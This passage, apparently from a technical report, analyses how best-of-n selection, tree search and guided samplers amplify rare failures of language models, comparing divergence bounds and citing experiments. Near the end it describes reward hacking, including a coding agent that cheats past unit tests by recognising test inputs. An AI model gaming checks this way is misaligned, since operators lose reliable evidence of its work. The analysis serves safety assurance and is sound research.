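A system can reach the bound even if its scorer makes no mistakes. Suppose a coding system runs every candidate program against unit tests before returning one, and a failure is a program that deletes files. The damage happens during testing, regardless of which program the user receives. If the base model produces such a program with probability exactly ε, the probability of damage is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

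### Four measures of the shift

The argument above uses the largest density ratio. Papers on best-of-n more often report an average measure of how far the distribution has moved, usually the KL divergence. Four such measures give very different bounds on the failure probability of the same best-of-16 service.

| Measure | Upper bound for best-of-16 | Resulting limit on failure | Failures a year |
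|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.78 | 0.78 | 246 million |
| KL divergence | 1.84 nats | 0.165 | 52 million |
| Chi-squared divergence | 7.26 | 0.0029 | 910,000 |
| Maximum density ratio | 16 | 0.000016 | 5,000 |

The first three bounds on the shift come from Mroueh's theorem and hold for ordinary best-of-n with any scorer. The bound on the density ratio holds for any selection rule.

Total variation is the largest amount by which selection changes the probability of any set of outputs. For best-of-16 with continuous scores, that set is the top-scoring 17% of outputs, whose probability rises to 95%. If only the total variation is known, the probability of the failure set could rise by that full amount, so the upper bound on the failure probability is ε + 0.78.

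For the KL divergence, sort all outputs into failures and non-failures. Merging outputs into groups cannot increase the divergence, so the failure probability q after selection must satisfy

q·log(q/ε) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) ≤ 1.84.

The largest q that does so is 0.165.

The chi-squared divergence is the average of (r − 1)² over base-model outputs, where r is the density ratio. Mroueh bounds it by (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) for best-of-n, so the average of r² is at most n²/(2n − 1), or 8.26 for n = 16. The failure probability after selection is the average of r over base-model outputs, with successes counted as zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of 8.26 × ε, or 0.0029. Wachi and colleagues prove a slightly sharper version, which bounds the change in the failure probability by 0.0027.

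All four limits are valid, but they differ because each measure, taken alone, allows a different range of distributions. Best-of-16 can fail at most 16 times in a million, but other distributions with the same KL divergence can fail 16.5% of the time.

### Why KL says little about rare failures

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and logarithms grow slowly. Raising a failure probability from one in a million to one in ten multiplies it by 100,000, but can require a KL divergence of as little as 1.06 nats, which is less than the 1.84 nats the formula allows for best-of-16.

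Improving the base model lowers the limit from the KL divergence much less than the limit from the density ratio. If the model's failure probability ε drops from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², the KL limit drops only from 0.165 to 0.076, because it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log(1/ε). The density-ratio limit drops by a factor of a million.

Block and Polyanskiy construct a pair of distributions that shows this weakness. As an illustration with our own numbers, suppose an event has probability 0.00001 under the first distribution and 0.02 under the second. The event is 2,000 times as likely under the second, yet the KL divergence is only 0.13 nats. Best-of-2 had the same divergence in the earlier model with two equally likely answers, where neither answer became more than 1.5 times as likely.

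They also prove a general limit on how often large density ratios occur. For KL divergence, the share of selected outputs with a ratio above M is at most 2·KL/log(M/2). At 1.84 nats, this bound still allows up to 28% of selected outputs to have become over a million times as likely.

Researchers studying errors in probabilistic models met the same problem well before language models. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) notes that KL divergence gives tight bounds on ordinary probabilities but is not useful for rare events. It instead uses the Rényi divergences, a family that puts more weight on large density ratios as its order α increases. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is a transformation of chi-squared, and infinite order is the logarithm of the maximum ratio.

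Mroueh's bound for this family, combined with Hölder's inequality, limits the failure probability after best-of-n to

n · (α(n − 1) + 1)^(−1/α) · ε^(1 − 1/α).

In the running example, order 2 gives a bound of 0.0029, order 10 gives 0.000039, and the bound approaches 0.000016 as the order α grows. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) chooses the order that gives the smallest bound for the given event, and treats infinite order as a much cruder option. But no finite order does noticeably better than infinite order for best-of-16 and one-in-a-million failures, because the maximum ratio is only 16.

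The choice of measure matters most for fine-tuned models, which lack best-of-n's upper bound on the density ratio. If a developer reports only that such a model is "1.84 nats from the base model, the same as best-of-16", readers can conclude only that its failure probability is at most 0.165.

### A condition that makes KL usable

A KL divergence says more about rare failures if the log ratio rarely strays far above its average. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, prove a bound of this kind as part of a method for limiting how often a model reproduces copyrighted work. Let K be the KL divergence in nats. Suppose that, among selected outputs, the log ratio lies within a fraction a of K, between (1 − a)K and (1 + a)K, except with probability d. Then for every failure set,

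P(failure after selection) ≤ e^((1 + a)K) · ε + d.

Their paper measures divergence in bits, so its version has a power of 2 in place of e.

The proof divides the failures into two groups. Failures with a log ratio of at most (1 + a)K have become at most e^((1 + a)K) times as likely, so together they contribute no more than the first term. The remaining failures have log ratios above (1 + a)K, and outputs with such ratios have total probability at most d. The argument works for any failure set, including one that nobody considered when measuring the ratios.

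The additive term d can make the bound weak. In best-of-16 with continuous scores, K is 1.84 and the log ratio can reach log 16, or 2.77, which is 51% above K. With a = 0.25, the multiplier is only 9.9, but 40% of selected outputs have log ratios above the allowed range, so the bound on failure is above 0.4. Setting a = 0.51 extends the allowed range to the maximum log ratio. Because the proof uses only deviations above the average, d can then be zero, and the bound becomes 16ε again.

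For a system without a known ceiling, d must be about as small as the failure probability the operator wants to guarantee. Testing could establish this in principle, but showing with 99% confidence that d is below one in 100,000 would take about 530,000 selected outputs on one prompt. The tester would have to compute the density ratio of every output and find none too high. Counting failures directly may then be simpler.

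### The exact amplification factor

The n-fold increase is a worst case, and what a particular scorer does depends on where it ranks the failures. For continuous scores, an output at score quantile u has the density ratio n·u^(n−1). Averaging this ratio over the base model's failures gives

amplification factor = n · E[u^(n−1) | failure].

The expectation runs over failures as the base model produces them.

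If the score is independent of failure, the quantiles of failures are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of u^(n−1) is then 1/n and the factor is 1, so selection leaves the failure rate unchanged however many candidates the system draws. The factor is close to n if failures take the highest scores and nε is small, and close to 0 if failures take the lowest scores.

| Where the failures score | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
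|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All at the median | 0.5 | 0.0005 | almost 0 |
| All at the 90th percentile | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.08 |
| All at the 99th percentile | 3.9 | 13.8 | 34 |
| 90% at the bottom, 10% at the top | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| All at the top | 4 | 16 | 64 |

For failures that score at the 90th percentile, the factor by which selection multiplies the failure rate peaks at 3.9 with about ten candidates. It then falls because selection increasingly picks higher-scoring outputs instead. With 64 candidates, these failures are rarer than in the base model. Testing at one value of n therefore cannot replace testing at another.

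In the row with 90% at the bottom, the scorer gives nine out of ten failures the lowest scores and the rest the highest. Selecting from four candidates with this scorer lowers the failure rate, but selecting from 16 raises it by 60%, and selecting from 64 raises it more than sixfold. As a rule of thumb, selecting from n candidates raises the failure rate once more than 1/n of the failures score near the very top.

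An operator could use this formula to claim a factor smaller than n. If at most a share s of failures score above quantile t, the factor is at most n·(s + (1 − s)·t^(n−1)). With s = 1%, t = 0.3 and n = 16, that is 0.16, so selection would cut the failure rate by more than 80%. But evidence about s is hard to get. To rule out, with 95% confidence, that 1/16 of failures score near the top, an operator needs 47 failures from the base model, none with a top score. If the base model fails once in a million draws, collecting them takes about 47 million draws. Failures that testers provoke by other means are easier to collect, but the scorer may rank them differently.

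Wachi and colleagues found that choosing among responses that pass a safety filter can raise or lower the rate of unsafe outputs, depending on the reward model. They drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful test prompts, removed those that the filter rejected, and used a reward model to choose among the rest. They then used a separate classifier to judge whether the chosen response was unsafe. With one candidate, 9.1% of the responses that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 candidates, selection by the reward model Beaver raised the rate to 13.4%, while selection by another, Skywork, lowered it to 6.8%.

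The candidates, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were identical in both runs. In 1.6% of cases, every response that passed the filter was unsafe, so neither reward model could have chosen a safe one. The difference between the runs came entirely from how the two models ranked safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts. With a base failure rate near one in ten and 256 candidates, the general bound is practically 1, so it gives no useful limit for either model.

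### Other kinds of guarantee

Many guarantees are not upper limits on failure. The table below shows what remains of each when any rule, even an adversarial one, chooses among n independent candidates.

| Guarantee for the base model | What remains after selection | Example with n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| An output is impossible | It stays impossible | 0 stays 0 |
| Failure probability at most ε on every prompt | At most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ on every prompt | 0.000001 becomes 0.000016 |
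| Failure probability at most ε on average over prompts | At most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ on average over the same prompts | 0.000001 becomes 0.000016 |
| A property holds in at least a share δ of outputs | It holds in at least δⁿ | 0.99 becomes 0.85; 0.5 becomes 0.000015 |
| The root-mean-square loss is at most R | The average loss is at most √n · R | 4R |
| Stated confidences or prediction sets are calibrated | Calibration must be redone | No general value |

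A guarantee that the base model cannot produce a given output survives selection, because a selection rule can return only what the model produced. For instance, a decoder that blocks every token a grammar disallows guarantees valid syntax for all n candidates, and so for the winner. The probability of the unwanted output must be exactly zero. A failure that never appeared in a million test draws may be rare rather than impossible.

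A guarantee on the average failure rate over prompts survives because 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ is concave in ε, so variation in ε between prompts can only lower the average after selection. In the earlier example, where one prompt in a thousand fails once in a thousand draws and the rest never fail, a hostile best-of-16 rule multiplies the average failure rate by 15.9. If instead one prompt in a million always fails and the rest never do, the factor is 1, because selection cannot raise that prompt's failure rate.

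This argument assumes the same n for every prompt. Some systems draw more candidates for hard prompts, which may be the ones where the base model fails. If a service usually draws 4 candidates but 256 for hard prompts, the worst-case factor for failures on the hard prompts is 256, even though the average number of draws is far lower. The operator must either use the largest n or average the product n·ε over prompts.

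A guarantee that something happens often is more fragile. The system is certain to return an output with the property only if all n candidates have it, so the guarantee falls to δⁿ. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, a scorer that always ranks answers above refusals can lower the refusal rate to 85% with 16 candidates. The calculation is the same as for failures, with a non-refusal counted as the failure. The loss is far more severe when δ is moderate, as in a guarantee that half of all answers to a contested question present a particular view. A scorer that ranks answers with that view below the others can nearly eliminate it.

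If a loss is never negative, the density-ratio ceiling implies that selection multiplies its average by at most n. If the losses do not vary too much, their root-mean-square gives a tighter limit. The average of r² is at most n for any rule, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the average loss after selection is at most √n times the root-mean-square loss under the base model. For ordinary best-of-16, Mroueh's chi-squared bound reduces this multiplier from 4 to 2.9. The mean loss alone is not enough to calculate this limit, because a few very large losses can make the root-mean-square much larger than the mean.

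Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to errors in the reward model in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* Their guarantee for the true quality of best-of-n answers includes a penalty proportional to √n times the reward model's root-mean-square error on base-model outputs. They also construct cases in which best-of-n loses that much quality, up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove the growth with n. For example, if a reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chi-squared bound limits its average error on selected answers to 0.14 with 16 candidates and 0.28 with 64.

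### Calibration and conformal coverage

A score or stated confidence is calibrated if it matches reality on average, so that answers with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. Selection disturbs calibration because an answer can win by being good or by receiving too high a score. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the size of this effect for normally distributed errors. If 16 candidates are equally good, the winner's score is on average too high by 1.77 standard deviations of the scorer's error. If differences in true quality account for three quarters of the variance in scores, the overestimate is half as large. In both cases, it grows with the number of candidates.

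Best-of-n can harm calibration even when the verifier makes no random errors. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves this for answers that report their own confidence, when the true chance of success is below the level required for acting. Among answers that report enough confidence to pass, the verifier never scores a more confident one lower, so best-of-n favours the most overconfident answers.

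Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee. It uses past cases with known answers to construct a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee requires that new cases statistically resemble the past ones and that the system does not choose the set after seeing the alternatives.

In *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) analyze a system that constructs K prediction sets and returns the smallest, since small sets are more informative. In their worst case, a randomly chosen method returns an empty set each time, while the others return every possible answer. With 16 methods, each one covers the right answer 93.75% of the time, yet the smallest set never contains it. In another of their examples, each set is independently empty with probability α and otherwise complete. The smallest set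 then misses the right answer with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K, or 56% for 16 sets that each miss 5% of the time. This is the formula for failures after selection, with an empty set counted as a failure.

One remedy is to build each of the K sets with a miss rate of α/K. With 16 sets and a 5% target miss rate, each set needs 99.7% coverage. This makes the sets larger, which defeats part of the purpose of choosing the smallest. Hegazy and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing a set at random, with limits on each set's chance of selection. If no set's chance can rise above twice a value fixed in advance, the miss rate at most doubles, whatever K is.

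Recalibrating on the selected cases can avoid this correction, but the calibration data must reflect the selection. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) simulates a system that receives cases one at a time and makes predictions only for those that pass a selection rule. The target miss rate on the selected cases was 40%, and all but one of the existing ways of choosing calibration data failed to maintain it. The paper's own methods use only past cases that remain statistically interchangeable with the new one after selection, and they met the target exactly.

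## Tree search and selection at each step

The nε bound doesn't cover tree search, because the system uses scores to choose which unfinished outputs the base model continues. Selecting among four continuations at each of ten points in an output can raise the limit on the density ratio from 4 to 4¹⁰, or about a million, even though the system generates no more tokens than best-of-4 does.

### Three ways to search

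A search divides each output into blocks, which may be a fixed number of tokens or a step of reasoning such as a paragraph. The scorer must rate a prefix, the text written so far. A process reward model estimates whether each step is correct, while a value model estimates the chance that the prefix will lead to a good final answer. The two can disagree, and Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, give the example of a step that restates the problem, which is correct but brings the solution no closer.

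Blockwise best-of-k is the simplest search. The system draws k candidates for the next block from the base model, keeps the highest-scoring one, and repeats from there until the output ends.

Beam search keeps b prefixes instead of one. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) uses a version in which the system draws K first blocks and keeps the b best. It then draws K/b continuations of each kept prefix, scores all K together, and again keeps the b best. The search ends with b finished outputs, and the system picks one by score or by majority vote.

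Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree over many simulations. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, describe four phases. The search first moves down from the prompt to the edge of the tree, then adds new steps sampled from the base model. The base model continues from one of these steps until the output is finished. Finally, the search uses that output's score to update the average scores and visit counts along the path.

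### Limits for blockwise selection

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of blockwise best-of-k from the base model satisfies

KL ≤ (expected number of blocks) × (log k − (k − 1)/k).

An output's probability is the product of its blocks' probabilities, each given the text before it, so the logarithm of its density ratio is a sum with one term per block. After any prefix, the choice of the next block is ordinary best-of-k, so its term averages at most log k − (k − 1)/k. Adding these bounds over the blocks gives the theorem, which holds for any way of scoring prefixes. The expected number of blocks is calculated over selected outputs, so a scorer that gives long answers higher scores also raises the limit.

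The density ratio of blockwise best-of-k to the base model is at most kᵐ, where m is the number of blocks in an output. A real system draws blocks only when it reaches them, but it could draw the whole tree before scoring anything without changing the output distribution, because blocks on unvisited branches don't affect the answer. The full tree has k first blocks, k second blocks after each of those, and so on for m levels, which gives kᵐ finished outputs, the leaves of the tree. Each block is drawn from the base model given the text before it, so each leaf, taken alone, follows the base distribution. Blockwise best-of-k returns one of these leaves, so it can return an output y only if y is among them, and the probability of that is at most kᵐ times the base probability of y.

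The limit kᵐ holds for any rule that picks a path through the tree. Blockwise best-of-k comes close to this limit when every block of an output is the top-scoring continuation of its prefix and very unlikely under the base model, because each choice then multiplies the block's probability by nearly k. Beam search that keeps b prefixes and samples k continuations of each, starting from bk first blocks, has a limit of b·kᵐ.

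In the following table, k = 4 and the number of blocks in a fixed-length output increases from row to row. Each row's search generates as many tokens as four full candidates. The last column is calculated from a certificate that a whole output fails at most once in a million draws.

| Blocks | KL limit (nats) | Density ratio limit | Resulting limit on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 4 | 0.000004 |
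| 2 | 1.27 | 16 | 0.000016 |
| 5 | 3.18 | 1,024 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 6.36 | 1,048,576 | none |

With two blocks, the search has the same limit on failure as best-of-16 and uses a quarter of the tokens. With ten blocks, the density-ratio limit exceeds a million, so the certificate no longer rules anything out. The KL limit is slightly better, because 6.36 nats still imply a failure probability of at most 0.51, but that bound is too high to be useful to any operator.

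Ordinary best-of-n would need about 1,575 candidates to reach the same KL limit of 6.36 nats. Its density ratio would then be at most 1,575, which would keep the failure probability below 0.0016. Two systems with the same KL limit can thus have density-ratio limits that differ by a factor of more than 600.

Selection at each step can make harmful answers far more common, so the loss of the certificate is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose a harmful answer requires ten harmful blocks in a row, and the base model writes each with probability 0.251, whatever came before. Direct sampling then produces a harmful answer about once in a million draws. If the scorer rates the harmful block higher at each step, perhaps because it is more detailed, blockwise best-of-4 picks a harmful block with probability 0.686. All ten blocks are then harmful in 2.3% of answers, about 23,000 times as often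 as with direct sampling. With the same model and scorer, best-of-4 over whole outputs would produce a harmful answer at most four times in a million.

Published searches often use more than ten steps. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes a beam search of up to 20 steps, with four candidates per beam at each step. A full tree with four branches at each of 20 levels has about a trillion leaves.

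### Certificates that hold after every prefix

A certificate that bounds the failure probability at each step weakens much less under search. Suppose that after every possible prefix without a failure, the next block completes a failure with probability at most δ. Direct samples of m blocks then fail with probability at most mδ. Blockwise best-of-k draws k blocks after one prefix at each step, and the chance that any of them completes a failure is at most kδ. Over m steps the bound is kmδ, only k times the bound for direct samples.

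With m = 10 blocks and a per-block failure bound of δ = 10⁻⁷, a direct sample fails with probability at most one in a million, and blockwise best-of-4 with probability at most four in a million. These bounds hold however the scores direct the search, because the certificate covers every prefix the search could reach. The argument therefore extends to the other searches, whose failure probability is at most δ times the expected number of blocks they generate. A Monte Carlo tree search with 1,600 simulations of ten blocks each would have a bound of 0.0016, which is weak but still informative.

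Such a certificate is much harder to obtain than one for whole outputs. A guarantee for every prompt does not cover what the model does once it has written half of a harmful answer. In the example with ten harmful blocks, the model completes the failure with probability 0.251 after the ninth, so no small δ exists even though whole outputs fail only once in a million draws. Tests on prefixes sampled from the base model cannot establish δ, because the search may select prefixes that the base model almost never writes. Some hard constraints do provide such a certificate. For example, the grammar-constrained decoder from the previous section has δ = 0 for syntax errors, so its guarantee holds under any search.

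### Searches that choose only at the end

Sampling outputs in a tree does not by itself weaken the nε bound. Suppose the system draws four first halves, draws four second halves for each, and applies the scorer only after all 16 outputs are finished. Outputs that share a first half are not independent, but each one alone is a draw from the base model, so the bound is still 16ε. Sharing the first halves also saves tokens, because the tree uses only as many as ten full outputs.

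The finished outputs are ordinary draws only if the operator chooses the shape of the tree without looking at the scores. If the scores decide which first halves get a continuation, the limit depends on the number of leaves in the full tree, including those on branches that the search cut off. Most of the tree searches that Cinquin and colleagues tested finished about as many solutions as the best-of-8 system they compared them with, but the limit of 8ε applies only to best-of-8.

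### Monte Carlo tree search as a regularized policy

Monte Carlo tree search has no selection formula as simple as uᵏ, but its visit counts follow a known pattern. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, study the rule in AlphaZero, a family of game-playing programs. At each position, the search tries the action a with the largest value of

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

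Here Q(a) is the search's current estimate of the action's value, and p(a) is the probability a trained network gives the action before the search. N is the total number of visits to the position, n(a) is the number of those visits in which the search chose a, and c is a constant. In a language model, the actions would be next steps and p would come from the base model.

Grill and colleagues prove that this rule always picks an action whose share of visits is at or below its share in a particular target distribution. (They add one extra visit per action to avoid dividing by zero.) The target is the distribution y that maximizes

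(average of Q under y) − λ · KL(p‖y), with λ = c√N/(A + N),

where A is the number of actions. The solution is y(a) = λ·p(a)/(α − Q(a)), with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the target stays constant during the search, no action's share of visits differs from it by more than (A − 1)/(A + N). An older variant of the search, called UCT, follows a similar target with another divergence in place of KL.

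The penalty resembles the one in reinforcement learning, but it gives little protection against rare failures. It weakens roughly as 1/√N, so the search relies more on the scores as the number of simulations N grows. For example, suppose c = 1 and there are two possible steps, one with a base probability of 1% and a search value of 1, and the other with a search value of 0. If those values stay fixed, the target gives the unlikely step a probability of 78% after 16 simulations and 98% after 1,600.

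The KL divergence here also runs in the opposite direction from the one used for best-of-n, because it averages over the base model's choices. It becomes very large when the search drops a step that the base model would often take, but increases only slightly when the search makes a rare step common. Raising a step's probability from one in a million to one in ten requires at least 1.06 nats in the direction used for best-of-n, but only 0.11 nats in this one.

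The theorem describes one choice at one position. It applies to a system that samples its next step in proportion to the visit counts, as AlphaZero does, but not to one that returns the highest-scoring finished answer. A search over language-model steps also cannot list every possible step, so it usually draws a few from the base model at each node. For a path of m steps with at most k drawn at each node, an operator can still use the limit kᵐ.

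### Experiments with process reward models

Search methods rely more on the scorer than best-of-n does, and they use it early in a solution, where it is least reliable. Cinquin and colleagues measured this on 23 sets of mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its process reward model. The correlation between the scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps before the end. Best-of-8 reached an average accuracy of 72.7%, the better of two beam searches 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. These differences were not statistically significant, but the searches generated considerably more tokens.

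Tree search can lose its advantage over repeated sampling as the budget grows. Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished output is correct. With a single finished output, search guided by a process reward model solved 13.5 percentage points more of the level-4 problems in the MATH benchmark. With 32 outputs, it solved 43.8 points fewer. Scoring errors had often caused the search to discard every prefix that could still lead to a correct answer. In searches guided by a value model, such mistakes accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems. Coverage puts search at a disadvantage because it rewards variety, which search deliberately reduces, but a search that discards every correct path also can't produce a correct final answer.

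Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer an explanation based on noise in the scores. They assume one correct continuation among n, with a true quality that exceeds the others by Δ, and a scorer whose errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The highest score among the wrong continuations is inflated by about σ√(2·log(n − 1)). This exceeds the quality gap Δ once n is above

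1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

A scorer with Δ/σ = 2.33 could therefore support 16 continuations at each step, while one with a ratio well below 1 could support only about two.

The experiments used three models with seven or eight billion parameters on 5,975 questions. When a process reward model scored the candidates, widening the beam from one to four raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. When the score was perplexity, which measures how predictable its own text is to the model, the wider beam left accuracy unchanged for one model and lowered it by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. The standard errors for those two models at width four were 2.7 and 3.4 points, so the losses are uncertain.

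Noise in the scores cannot fully explain why search would do worse than a single sample. In the model with one correct continuation, that continuation still has the highest expected score, so choosing by score is never worse than choosing at random. A real loss requires a scorer that systematically favours bad steps. Dalal and colleagues' logs fit this explanation, since the wrong path consistently had the better perplexity score in 25 cases where a single sample was right and the wide beam was wrong.

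Fadeeva and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a process reward model outside its training domain. They ran Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B Instruct on five benchmarks, and only MATH matches the reward model's training data.

| Benchmark | One sample | Beam search with step scores | Beam search with value scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.6% | 77.4% | 80.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.6% | 38.5% | 43.8% |
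| ScienceQA | 56.0% | 44.8% | 64.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1% | 31.1% | 49.9% |
| Knights & Knaves | 44.2% | 38.0% | 55.0% |

On the last three benchmarks, beam search with step scores did worse than a single sample, although it generated on average about 34 times as many tokens. Beam search with scores that estimate the final outcome did not do worse. When the number of beams and the number of continuations increased together on subsets of 100 problems, accuracy with step scores began to fall at about five of each on OlympiadBench and three of each on ScienceQA.

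### Samplers that aim at a stated distribution

Welleck and colleagues' survey separates algorithms that maximize a score from those that sample from a specified target distribution. The second kind has an advantage for a certificate because the target can limit the density ratio to the base model, however many steps the sampler takes. Suppose the target multiplies each output's base probability by a weight between 0 and 1 and divides by Z, the average weight of a base-model output. The density ratio then cannot exceed 1/Z. If the weight is a perfectly calibrated verifier's probability that the answer is correct, Z is the base model's chance of solving the problem. If the base model solves a problem one time in ten, the target makes no output more than ten times as likely as it is under the base model.

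However, the sampler's output distribution must also be close to its target distribution. The failure probability is at most ε/Z plus the total variation distance between the two. If ε is one in a million and Z = 0.1, then ε/Z is 0.00001, and a distance of even 0.001 would be a hundred times as large.

Particle filtering is one such sampler. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) extends N partial outputs, called particles, by one step each and scores them. It then draws N particles with replacement, so high-scoring ones tend to multiply, but lower-scoring ones can still survive. The stated target is the base distribution conditioned on every step being accepted, where the process reward model supplies the acceptance probabilities. The published algorithm resamples in proportion to the exponential of the score, which matches this target only if each step's score is the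 logarithm of its acceptance probability. An operator would therefore have to derive the target from the weights the program uses. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) weights each prefix by the ratio of its score to the previous prefix's score. These ratios cancel when multiplied along a path, leaving only the score of the finished output.

Puri and colleagues report that, as the compute budget grew, accuracy on mathematics problems improved 4 to 16 times faster with particle filtering than with deterministic search. However, a particle filter converges to its target distribution only as the number of particles, N, grows. For a fixed N and m steps, the pre-drawn tree gives an upper bound of Nᵐ on the density ratio, because one particle can supply all N copies at every step.

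Fadeeva and colleagues instead accept or reject each proposed step at random, with a probability based on both a step score and a value score. After five rejections, the system picks among the rejected steps by weight. If the scores are exact, the distance from the target distribution at each step shrinks at least as fast as (1 − z)^C/C, where z is the average acceptance probability and C is the cap on rejections. With the mildest setting, the system hit the cap at 46% of steps, so the distance could be substantial. The only guarantee that doesn't rely on the target is that an eight-step solution becomes at most 5⁸, or about 390,000, times as likely. The system generates several solutions this way and chooses the final answer by a vote among them. The method's best average accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 58.7% for beam search with value scores. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a particle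 method that also aims at a target distribution, reached 57.5%, so aiming at a target did not by itself guarantee better answers.

Small scoring errors can also accumulate over many steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) examines a sampler that chooses each step with probability proportional to its base probability times the estimated value of the resulting prefix. If the values are exact, the sampler reproduces the target distribution. It can be exponentially faster than rejection sampling on whole outputs, because the density ratio may be at most 2 at each step but reach 2ᴴ over H steps.

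Their counterexample has a base model that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a target that forbids *c*. If the value model overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%, the sampler writes *a* with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. The total variation distance from the target is about 0.19 after 100 letters and 0.55 after 1,000. A string of 100 *a*'s is 105 times as likely as under the target.

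A remedy called VGB lets the sampler erase steps. From any prefix, it stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it either adds a step or goes back one. The weight for adding a step is the step's base probability times the new prefix's estimated value, and the weight for going back is the current prefix's estimated value. If the final scores are exact and every intermediate estimate is within a constant factor of the true value, the finished outputs converge to the target. The number of moves needed grows with H² and only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, so cutting the distance to the target from one in a hundred to one in a million takes about three times as many moves. If a run ends on an unfinished output, the system has to start again.

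In an experiment where a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the target's distribution of lengths better than the sampler without backtracking, with an average error of 70 against 92. But the convergence theorem does not cover the program used in the experiments, because that program stops at the first finished output, which can bias the distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that, with a value model that is accurate only on average, VGB rarely makes a typical output of the target much less likely than it should be. This result does not limit how much more likely a failure can become.

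## When the reward model or verifier makes mistakes

The calibration examples showed that an answer can win because the scorer overrates it, and drawing more candidates makes this more likely. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually overestimates the item's value. A scorer that is accurate on nearly all of the base model's outputs can therefore still be wrong about many of the outputs that users receive.

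### Two kinds of failure

Suppose a base model fails once in 10,000 draws. The scorer gives 99% of these failures scores spread evenly over the bottom half of the base model's score distribution. It scores the other 1% above everything else the model writes. The table gives the number of failures per million answers.

| Candidates | Low-scoring failures | Overrated failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
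| 1 | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 4 | 16.4 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 0.003 | 16 | 16 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Low-scoring failures soon disappear from the output as n grows, because the system returns one only if every other candidate scores even lower. But overrated failures become about n times as common, because the system will return one if it appears anywhere among the candidates. With 16 candidates, the system fails a sixth as often as the base model, with 100 it fails equally often, and with 1,000 it fails ten times as often. With a million candidates, it would return an overrated failure 63% of the time.

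Tests at small n can therefore mislead. An operator who measured this system at n = 4 and n = 16 would find about 16 failures per million both times, and might wrongly conclude that the rate had levelled off. Three quarters of the failures at n = 4 are low-scoring, but practically all of those at n = 16 are overrated, and the rate of overrated failures will keep growing in proportion to n. Studying the base model's failures gives little warning of this, since only one in a hundred is overrated and an operator would have to draw about a million outputs, on average, to see one.

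Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that, as n grows, the probability that best-of-n returns a correct answer approaches the fraction of answers at the very top of the score range that are correct. In the example above, that fraction is zero, even though the scorer judges 99% of the failures correctly.

Common measures of a scorer's quality average over the whole range of scores, and some also overstate its quality by comparing candidates from different tasks. Iyengar compared the scores of correct and incorrect repairs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. A randomly chosen correct repair outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one 79% of the time when the two could come from different tasks, but 75% of the time when they came from the same task. Easy tasks had higher scores overall, which made the scorer look better in the pooled comparison. Best-of-n only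 compares candidates for the same prompt, so the 75% figure is the relevant one.

### Outputs that cheat past a verifier

Verifiers that only accept or reject have the same weakness. Suppose a coding agent solves a hard task honestly in 1% of runs and cheats in another 0.5%, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs. Both kinds of solution pass the tests. If the system resamples until something passes, one third of the solutions it returns will be cheats, and allowing more attempts doesn't change that share.

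| Cap on tries | Honest solution | Cheat | Nothing accepted | Honest solution if the tests caught every cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 14.3% | 7.2% | 78.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 52.0% | 26.0% | 22.1% | 63.4% |
| 300 | 66.0% | 33.0% | 1.1% | 95.1% |
| None | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 100% |

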